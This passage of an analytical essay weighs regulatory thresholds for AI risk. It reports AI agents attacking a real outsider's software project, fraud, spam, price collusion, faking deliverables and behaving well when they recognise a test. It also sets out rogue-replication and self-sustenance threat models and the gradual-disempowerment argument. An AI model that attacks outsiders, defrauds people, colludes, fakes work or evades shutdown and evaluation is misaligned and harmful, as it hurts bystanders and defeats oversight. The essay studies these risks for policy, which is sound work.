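During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it was mistaken, the incident would be a failure of understanding, and a more competent agent might have behaved better. AISI (2026) examined this question in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Alignment here means that a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given.

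Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe the technical work behind that post in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On a long task, an agent periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. The model continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the results of its actions. The researchers counted a run as an attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

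With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet even with all 16, it attacked in all 25 runs, so the facts that made the attack wrong had no visible effect on whether it attacked. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition might have worked better in the user's instructions, where a developer would normally put it.

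These answers show that Mythos 5 could recognize the harm when asked, so a simple mistake is an unlikely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues think it engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that no proper exercise would depend on attacking a stranger, so the stranger had to be part of the exercise. Every clearly invalid justification the researchers identified favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave such justifications more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of general ability does not explain them.

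The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they say their evidence is indirect. Anthropic examined its training to find out what caused similar reasoning in its own incidents and found no single cause.

### The case for testing disposition

If Mythos 5 could recognize the harm and attacked anyway, the hazard may be its disposition rather than its competence. A comparison between models supports this objection. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises that each offered a chance to attack an outsider. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning. The table lists each company's models from older to newer and also shows how they behaved in the replay of the July attack.

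| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Continued the attack in the replay | Main reason for holding back in the exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Often | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Consistently | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Often | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Often | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Never | Harmful or out of bounds |
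| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Often | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Often | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not comparable | Harmful or out of bounds |

The three Claude models newer than Mythos 5 attacked in at most 1 percent of runs. Anthropic probably did not achieve this by making them bad at long tasks. A competence threshold low enough to stop Mythos 5 would therefore probably stop some or all of them too. If the figures reflect how the models behave in real use, stopping them would be a false alarm. A threshold on the attack rate would let them through.

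OpenAI's models show the opposite trend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in tests before its public release, the model made more attacks than its two predecessors. Training can evidently make a newer model better or worse behaved, so competence alone doesn't determine how it behaves.

Still, capability and disposition are hard to measure separately. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles. A more competent model with the same disposition might have overcome them. A low attack rate can therefore reflect either good conduct or limited ability. The table's last column is an imperfect guide to which, because it relies on models' own accounts of their reasons.

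### Good behavior under observation

Newer Claude models also raised the possibility that someone was testing their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of its runs. They were also better at identifying the purpose of the exercise when asked. Their good behavior is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, for much the same reason that Cohen and colleagues distrust tests of capable planners. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized the test.

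A model that thinks the websites it visits are fake can look worse than it is, because it may attack expecting nobody to get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 percent may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But Mythos 5 was wrong about this in July, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation.

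Test awareness alone could explain the drop in attacks from 60 percent of runs with Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent with Mythos 5.1 only if the newer model noticed the test in roughly 99.5 percent of runs. This assumes that Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it notices the test and attacks as often as Mythos 5 when it doesn't. Such a high rate is possible, since a model may not write down everything that affects its behavior, but it seems unlikely. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had held back from training. Some of the improvement is probably real, though nobody can yet say how much.

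Other tests of the same models are less reassuring. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 rarely started an attack in the 100 exercises, but they often continued the July attack when the researchers placed them in the middle of it. Anthropic's September report describes another simulation, based on an incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library and 15 outside systems installed it. In that simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm in about 80 percent of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully in about 30 percent, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

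### Disposition as a threshold

If a regulator barred any model that attacks outsiders in more than 5 percent of test runs, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would both pass easily on AISI's exercises and fail by a wide margin on Anthropic's simulation. Tests of competence also give conflicting results, but a model that completes a difficult task has at least shown that it can, while a model that declines to attack has shown only that it declined in that situation.

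The record of disposition tests before release is also poor. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, it described the model's behavior in tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In AISI's later exercises, the attack rate was 60 percent for Mythos 5 and 8 percent for Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8 might have attacked more if it had not run out of room in about three quarters of its runs. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. AISI had also looked for bad dispositions before the incident. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by four models, but AISI cautioned that a sophisticated model might sabotage its work only when confident of success.

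Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs. If those runs were independent and the model was unaware of the test, the result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1 percent. Over 10,000 similar tasks, that could mean up to about 100 attacks.

Outside testers also depend on developers for access. AISI could study these models so closely because it had access to their full reasoning and could run them without filters. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. A threshold on disposition would need a law guaranteeing such access. Otherwise, regulators would have to rely on what developers report about their own products.

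For now, then, a disposition threshold could supplement a competence threshold but not replace it, even though disposition seems to explain much of the difference between Mythos 5 and its successors. A bad result on a disposition test is a good reason to restrict any model, but a highly competent model would need more than a good result to be freed from restrictions. The drawback of this rule is that Opus 5.5, which never attacked in either of AISI's tests, would face the same initial restrictions as Mythos 5. Regulators could relax these restrictions once evaluators had a test that such a model could not recognize as a test, or a way to check its disposition without relying on its behavior.

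## Acquiring resources: tests of whether agents can sustain themselves

A developer can restrict or withdraw a badly behaved agent only while the developer controls the computers the agent runs on. An agent that could earn money, rent computing power and keep itself running would not need its developer, so the developer could not stop it by cutting off its access. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls it rogue replication when an AI system obtains the resources it needs to operate independently of people, keeps them and evades shutdown.

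Self-sustenance is a promising narrow threshold because it is one concrete activity, like the server test suggested earlier as a bottleneck for escape.

### The component abilities

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, divided self-sustenance into parts. The agent has to make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and change its approach when one fails. They did not require it to break out of its developer's servers, since someone might leak or steal its weights. They also worried that, although evaluators can estimate what one copy of a model can do in an afternoon, it is much harder to estimate what a million copies could do over several years while improving themselves.

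The researchers built four agents from early versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each one 12 tasks that the researchers considered easier than surviving in the real world. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to tricking a student who had agreed to take part into revealing login details. When an agent refused an unethical step, a supervisor edited its reply so that it carried on, because the aim was to measure ability rather than willingness.

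The agents succeeded in 9 of 48 attempts, and all nine successes were on four easy tasks. They repeated commands that had already failed, invented results and misdiagnosed errors, which are failures that have little to do with any specialty. One agent, asked to ensure that its own program would always restart, issued a command that would have shut the program down if it had been running on that machine.

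In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a larger set of tests with 20 families of tasks that cover obtaining resources, copying out model weights, setting up copies on new computers and keeping those copies running. AISI concluded that none of the five models it tested posed a credible threat of replicating itself, but that they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The models struggled to pass the identity checks for opening an account and to set up copies that would last.

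In these scores, a task counted as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. An agent that succeeds in 7 percent of its attempts has about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. This scoring is a sensible way to look for the first signs of an ability, but it overstates what an agent could do when one failed attempt gets its account closed.

### Simulated businesses

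Researchers have tested the first component, making money, by having agents run small businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulated a vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, and had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the cash. Each step was easy, so the difficulty lay in doing them consistently for months. Backlund and Petersson pointed out that acquiring capital is useful in business and necessary in many scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous.

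The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. But every model had runs that collapsed. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated goods as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and declared the business closed. When its account continued to be charged the daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI. Such breakdowns did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone might not prevent them.

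The simulation has a harder successor, *Vending-Bench 2*. According to a summary by the research institute Epoch AI, it lasts a simulated year and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard published by the benchmark's developer, Andon Labs, with an average final balance of $15,515. Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times the leader's balance.

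Some of the models' commercial methods would be risky outside a simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a version with competing machines, the agents coordinated their prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed. Real competitors can stop dealing with a business that breaks an agreement, and regulators can prosecute price-fixing.

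*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger business, in which one agent managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Customer demand was based on a real company's sales records. Stock took three days to arrive, some of it expired, and every visit to a machine cost money. The researchers compared five models with a simple program that used fixed rules for ordering and pricing. Each started with 40,000 yuan.

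| Operator | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Quality of product choice (higher is better) | Stock wasted | Profit lost through poor pricing (yuan per machine per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.99 | 0.60% | 30.18 |
| Fixed rules | 211 | 1.03 | 0.17% | 4.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.82 | 0.27% | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 0.62 | 1.85% | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.50 | 0.16% | 1.32 |
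| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.66 | 0.60% | 3.29 |

All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the fixed rules, even though it set prices worst. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best prices and the least waste, but partly because it stocked too little, and its machines stood empty on a quarter of the days. Doing well on individual parts of the job therefore did not ensure that the business did well overall. The agents also had trouble learning from mistakes. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units of a product than the warehouse held, corrected the order, and then made the same mistake five days later.

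An agent that sustains itself must also pay for its own computing. In AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol could have done this easily, since it gained about 1,100 yuan (well over $100) for each dollar of computing it used.

### Businesses with real money

Agents have done much worse with real customers. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. The agent found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell harmful items. But it ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Employees also talked it into discounts. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes, then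 brought them back within days.

A second report on Anthropic's *Project Vend*, from December 2025, describes a clear improvement. Newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent must research prices and delivery times before quoting them had largely eliminated loss-making weeks. An AI "chief executive" added to supervise the shopkeeper helped little, perhaps because it ran on the same model and had the same weaknesses. People still stocked the shelves and got the agents out of trouble. The agents nearly agreed to an onion contract that US law forbids, and the shopkeeper accepted an unsupported claim that the staff had elected a colleague as its chief executive. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that in a newsroom, an agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish and ruined the business.

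Larger ventures have had similar problems. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that ran a café in Stockholm. It arranged electricity, permits and suppliers and advertised for staff, but it ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, and it bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Within about a month the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup. In San Francisco, an agent received $100,000 and a three-year lease to open a store, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September the store was losing money fast, according to reporting relayed by Slashdot in *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

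Agents that had to think of a business themselves did no better. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, mentions four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing. Bottleneck Labs, a start-up, reports in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) that it gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours. They earned nothing and used about $2,800 worth of computing. After email providers blocked its messages, one model billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Another collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them so much spam that a recipient complained in public.

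In December 2026 Andon Labs published the most recent of these trials. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. Each business had a bank account, a card, web hosting and email, but the agents could not contact strangers to win customers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that all 15 businesses lost money and made 12 sales in total, 11 of them by Claude. Astra came first without selling anything, with an average loss of $89, compared with $203 for Claude and $256 for Gemini. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

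Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so this trial cannot show that the agents would still be losing money after a year. But the series as a whole is hard to dismiss. The simulations may overstate agents' abilities because they supply a product that people want and customers who turn up every day, both of which a new business has to find. The real trials were also easier than self-sustenance in that the organizers provided the bank accounts and, as far as the published results show, nobody was trying to shut the businesses down.

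### Why METR thought self-sustenance very unlikely

In November 2025 METR assessed the risks of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, replicating on its own outside human control or automating AI research. METR judged that if the existing trend continued, agents developed over the next six months were very unlikely to be able to acquire, maintain and defend the resources they would need. It had measured the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 40 minutes and expected later OpenAI models to stay below 20 hours during that period, which it considered too low for either danger.

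METR measures the time horizon on orderly programming tasks, where it had found that agents generally do better than in messier settings. Earlier agents could solve difficult hour-long programming problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. METR expected that a rogue agent trying to operate despite fraud investigators and the police would need to be far more reliable, at much more complex work, than any benchmark requires.

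An agent can fail a fifth of its benchmark tasks and still score 80 percent, but one mistake while in hiding may get it shut down. If it has a 1 percent chance each day of making an error that leads to shutdown, its chance of lasting 180 days is only about 16 percent. Cutting the daily risk to 0.1 percent would raise that to 84 percent. Running several copies would help if they failed independently, but Anthropic warns that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons.

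METR's judgment had limits, most of which METR stated. It assumed no sudden breakthrough and relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication. The six-month forecast period ended in the spring of 2026, so it does not cover the models in the latest business trials. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 found that agents inside AI companies could start small unauthorized operations but were unlikely to sustain them against a serious investigation.

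### How much computing power could such agents hold?

People disagree about how much it would matter if an agent could sustain itself. Kinniment and colleagues imagine copies that spend their earnings on more copies, until there are so many that even unsophisticated crimes such as blackmail do serious damage. METR researchers who examined the scenario in 2024 found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents. Skeptics answer that a few identifiable companies own most advanced computing power, and that once rogue agents became a serious nuisance, these companies, along with banks and governments, would have strong reasons to cut them off.

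The population can grow only if a typical copy earns enough to pay for another before someone shuts it down. Suppose a copy has $5 a day left after paying for its computing, and starting another costs $200. It can pay for a new copy every 40 days. The population grows if copies last longer than that on average, and otherwise dies out. A strong outside response would shorten the copies' lives and reduce their income. In the real-money trials, most agents did not have even $5 a day left over, and without a surplus a copy cannot pay for another however long it survives.

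Better agents will presumably earn more, but so will their legitimate competitors. If companies can hire the same model openly, the price of its work should fall towards the cost of running it. A rogue copy has extra costs because it must stay hidden and replace any servers it loses. It would probably struggle to cover those costs through honest work and would have to steal or defraud people instead, which would give banks and the police more reason to pursue it.

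These are good reasons to doubt that rogue agents of roughly human ability could hold a large share of the world's computing power. If 1,000 copies doubled every two months unopposed, there would be 64,000 after a year, while companies would be adding agents of their own. The skeptics' case is weaker if governments fail to cooperate, some people shelter the agents, or the agents are much more capable than the people and systems pursuing them. Even a few thousand copies could defraud many people, and they would prevent the developer from recalling a model it had found to be dangerous.

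### Self-sustenance as a threshold

At the end of 2026, a threshold based on self-sustenance would raise few false alarms. Agents that can finish a day's programming alone still lost money in all 15 of Andon Labs' businesses. On this evidence, a limit on self-sustenance would allow these agents, while a limit on day-long programming tasks would stop them, so self-sustenance is currently the narrower criterion.

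It is less clear that the ability to support oneself is narrower than general competence. The agents in these trials forgot what they had ordered, repeated mistakes they had already corrected, and gave in to customers who pressed them. The same faults would make an agent bad at managing a building site or a hospital's supplies for a year. By correcting these faults to make agents more useful, developers will also remove most of what now prevents agents from supporting themselves. The threshold might then apply to nearly every agent that can run a business honestly.

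Regulators could avoid some of those false alarms by giving less weight to earning money, which many harmless agents will do, and more to tasks specific to an agent operating on its own. These are getting computing power without a legal identity and continuing to run while people try to stop it. Evaluators can test the first in a controlled setting. The second is harder to test because a simulated investigator may be less thorough than a real one, and nobody should release an agent to measure how well it evades real investigators.

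The threshold would also miss systems that never need to support themselves. In the July 2026 incident, AISI was paying for the computing when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Similarly, an employer pays to run an agent that replaces an accountant. So self-sustenance could serve as a threshold for only one route to loss of control.

An agent that is strong on some components and weak on others is not yet self-sustaining, since one missing component can be enough to stop it. But the danger isn't proportional to the number of tests passed, and an agent that passes 15 out of 20 may soon be able to pass the other five. A person may also be able to supply what is missing. An agent that can do everything except pass an identity check needs only one accomplice with a passport, whereas an agent that loses money every week needs someone to keep paying for it. Evaluators should therefore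 repeat the test with the kind of help one willing person could provide, and developers should act when an agent passes with that help, before it can pass without it.

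## Replacing human labor: loss of influence without a rogue AI

An agent that replaces an accountant doesn't have to escape or support itself. If agents replaced most workers, people could lose much of their influence over the economy and the state without any system disobeying an instruction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this loss could become irreversible and might end in human extinction.

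### Why firms and governments serve people

Firms and governments give most people at least some of what they want, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another reason is that these institutions can't function without people. A bakery needs bakers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate influence, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

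In the United States, labor receives about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Firms make what ordinary people want largely because ordinary people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, the money now paid in wages would go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would have less reason to make things for everyone else. Competition would push even reluctant managers to automate. The expectation of automation could also speed it up, because few people will spend years training for a job they expect AI to take.

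A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people educated, healthy and reasonably content. It also needs officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and depends less on its citizens. AI could reduce that dependence further, because an oil-funded state still needs human soldiers and AI could replace some of them.

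The comparison doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still staff their country's government offices, courts and army, so Norway is weak evidence about a state that needs neither its people's taxes nor their work.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to repeat them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's material could keep such an ideology going. The evidence for this is thin, and the main example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now lead some other companies' models to imitate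 it. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a pattern of behavior can spread partly through machines.

An obvious remedy is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to influence that government and public opinion. An income set by law is still much better than none, but it would last only if governments kept the law even when they could safely ignore the recipients.

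### No system has to disobey

Suppose a supermarket chain tells its AI agent to buy from the cheapest suppliers, an investment fund tells its agent to seek the highest return, and a ministry tells its agent to draft regulations. Each agent does its job well and satisfies its owner. The suppliers automate to keep the supermarket's business, the fund puts its money into data centers, and the regulations grow too complex for anyone to follow without AI. Ordinary people come to influence fewer and fewer decisions, though nobody intended this.

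The disposition tests that followed the July 2026 incident would not detect this danger, because all three agents would pass. Making AI systems more obedient could even speed up the process, since employers will give more work to systems they trust.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute kind, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment follows fairly directly if human labor loses most of its value and ownership doesn't spread. Much more has to go wrong for absolute disempowerment. Among other things, property rights, redistribution and elections must all fail to protect people who start out with them.

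The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption common to gradual scenarios of this type. This assumption could be wrong, because mass unemployment might reduce the spending that pays for new data centers or lead voters to restrict AI while their votes still count.

Chin treats AI with general capabilities as the hazard in this scenario, the displacement of workers as the harmful event, and people's loss of autonomy as the consequence. Chin classes the risk as unintentional and attributes it to many interacting systems. As a historical precedent, Chin cites the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion in share value within half an hour. The precedent is weak because prices soon rebounded and, as Chin acknowledges, nobody lost their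 autonomy.

### A model of wages under automation

Wages have risen over the past two centuries while machines replaced workers. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use an economic model to ask when wages would stop rising. They divide all work into small tasks and measure each task's complexity by how much computing a machine needs to perform it. People can do all the tasks, while machines can do only those below a certain complexity, and that limit rises as computing improves.

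The tasks complement one another, so extra output of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. For example, a restaurant with ten cooks and one waiter gains more from a second waiter than from an eleventh cook.

A small version of the model has one worker and *K* machines, each of which is as productive as the worker at any task it can do. Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. If the tasks complement one another as strongly as in Korinek and Suh's simulations (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), then:

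output = 1 / [Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²]

wage = [(1 − Φ) × output]²

These formulas hold until machines can do *K*/(*K* + 1) of the tasks, which is 91 percent with 10 machines and 99 percent with 100. Beyond that point the wage is 1, the same as before any automation.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage with 10 machines | Worker's share of output with 10 machines | Wage with 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
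| 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 91% | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 65% | 10.0 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 38% | 18.6 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 11% | 30.5 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 9% | 1.0 |

Wages rise at first because the worker can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, which limit total output. Wages fall when so few of these tasks remain that there is more than enough labor to do them. The worker then has to compete with machines on tasks they can do, and earns only what a machine earns. With 10 machines, full automation multiplies output by 11, but the worker receives only one eleventh of it.

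The wage depends on whether there are tasks that machines can never do. If they can never do the last 10 percent of tasks, the wage rises from 1.2 with 10 machines to 30.5 with 100, and approaches a ceiling of 100 as more are added. If machines can do every task, the wage stays at 1 however many there are.

Wages also depend on how fast automation proceeds. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages can rise forever if there is an endless supply of harder tasks and the share left to people shrinks by less than 18 percent a year. If it shrinks faster, investment can't keep up and wages collapse. In their simulations, wages also collapse before automation is complete if machines can do every task within 20 years. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse and then start to recover after about nine years. A fixed supply of land or minerals limits investment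 and eventually brings wages down, even when some tasks always remain for people.

A collapse in wages need not mean poverty. Korinek and Suh find that if AI also automates research, better technology can make wages rise again. But the worker's share of output would still be tiny, and people's influence probably depends more on that share than on the amount they earn. The basic model also has a single household that supplies the labor and owns all the machines, so its total income rises even as its wage collapses, but most real households own few machines.

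### How much paid work AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests whether agents can complete whole freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement or an architect's floor plan. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects come from professionals on the freelance marketplace Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and count it as a success if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The benchmark leaves out physical work, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to judge.

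The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026, although better software and bigger computing budgets may explain some of that gain. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for November: 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The best score therefore rose about sixteenfold in 13 months.

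In July, the agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that take humans longer. The Center for AI Safety notes that agents still could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but finished in minutes some coding work that takes a person hours. For replacing people across the economy, the variety of tasks an agent can do may therefore matter more than their length.

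GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, gives a much higher figure. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations that contribute heavily to the US economy, and they take a professional about seven hours on average. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that on a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's 83 percent of the time. That result dates from March 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 percent. Anyone who wants a single number for how much work AI can do has to explain this gap, much of which must come from the choice of tasks.

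Neither benchmark measures whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. An accountant also has to work out what a confused client needs, remember last year's dispute with the tax office, and take responsibility for mistakes. In December, Fable 5.2 ran five businesses without a brief and lost money in all of them.

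Robots can do much more physical work than they are used for. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that they can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Better AI might make robots more useful for the same price, but the estimate is still a reason not to treat a list of what machines can do as a forecast of who will lose a job.

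### Employment so far

The labor market has so far changed less than the benchmarks might suggest. Potts (2026) reports in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found less adoption of AI at work than the industry's claims imply.

Young workers may be an exception. Tawil cites a Stanford study from November 2025 which found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to others, while employment of older workers had not changed. Other researchers dispute how much AI has affected jobs. If the Stanford result is right, firms are mostly hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing experienced staff. This would be easy to miss in overall employment figures. It could also leave some professions short of experienced people later, which would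 give firms another reason to automate.

Employment in other occupations has held up surprisingly well. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) observes that the number of radiologists has grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that they would be practically extinct within five years. The number of translators has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. When a task becomes cheaper, people often want more of it.

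These cases fit Korinek and Suh's model, in which partial automation makes the remaining human work more valuable. AI can do only part of a radiologist's job, so the cases are weak evidence about what would happen if it could do all of it.

### Why adoption might take decades

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that no laboratory advance at an AI company will suddenly put everyone out of work. Companies first have to turn a model's abilities into products, and people have to learn to use them. Whole industries then have to reorganize, which he expects to take decades. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged their factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

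Software engineers are a useful test because they adopted AI early. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of their work. The rest was deciding what to build, and testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, a team would finish its work in two-thirds of the time, making it 1.5 times as productive.

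Unreliability also slows adoption. If an agent succeeds 70 percent of the time and always on the same tasks, a firm can hand those tasks over. If it could fail at any task three times in ten, someone has to check everything it does. Narayanan's group found that agents' accuracy rose sharply over about two years while their reliability improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

He expects people to spend more of their time judging and directing what AI produces. The Remote Labor Index offers some support for this. Its developers tried replacing their human evaluators with an AI judge, which passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to build a 3D model of a bathroom but faked a picture of it with an image generator, which a judge can catch only by opening the 3D model. But the AI judge failed largely because AI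 was still poor at operating professional software, and AI developers are working hard to change that.

Narayanan partly agrees with Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks that a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be disastrous for human dignity and democracy, even if every system were aligned. They disagree about whether people can prevent it. Narayanan expects decades of gradual adoption in which policy can set limits, while Kulveit and colleagues expect any firm or country that sets such limits alone to lose out to its competitors. Slow adoption is a good reply to predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but a much weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who already describe the loss of human influence as gradual.

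### Three positions on jobs

Tawil sorts opinion into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labor within roughly a decade. They think AI will be able to do most of the tasks, employers will prefer it, and too few new jobs will appear. For example, four self-checkout machines with one attendant can replace four cashiers without creating work for the other three.

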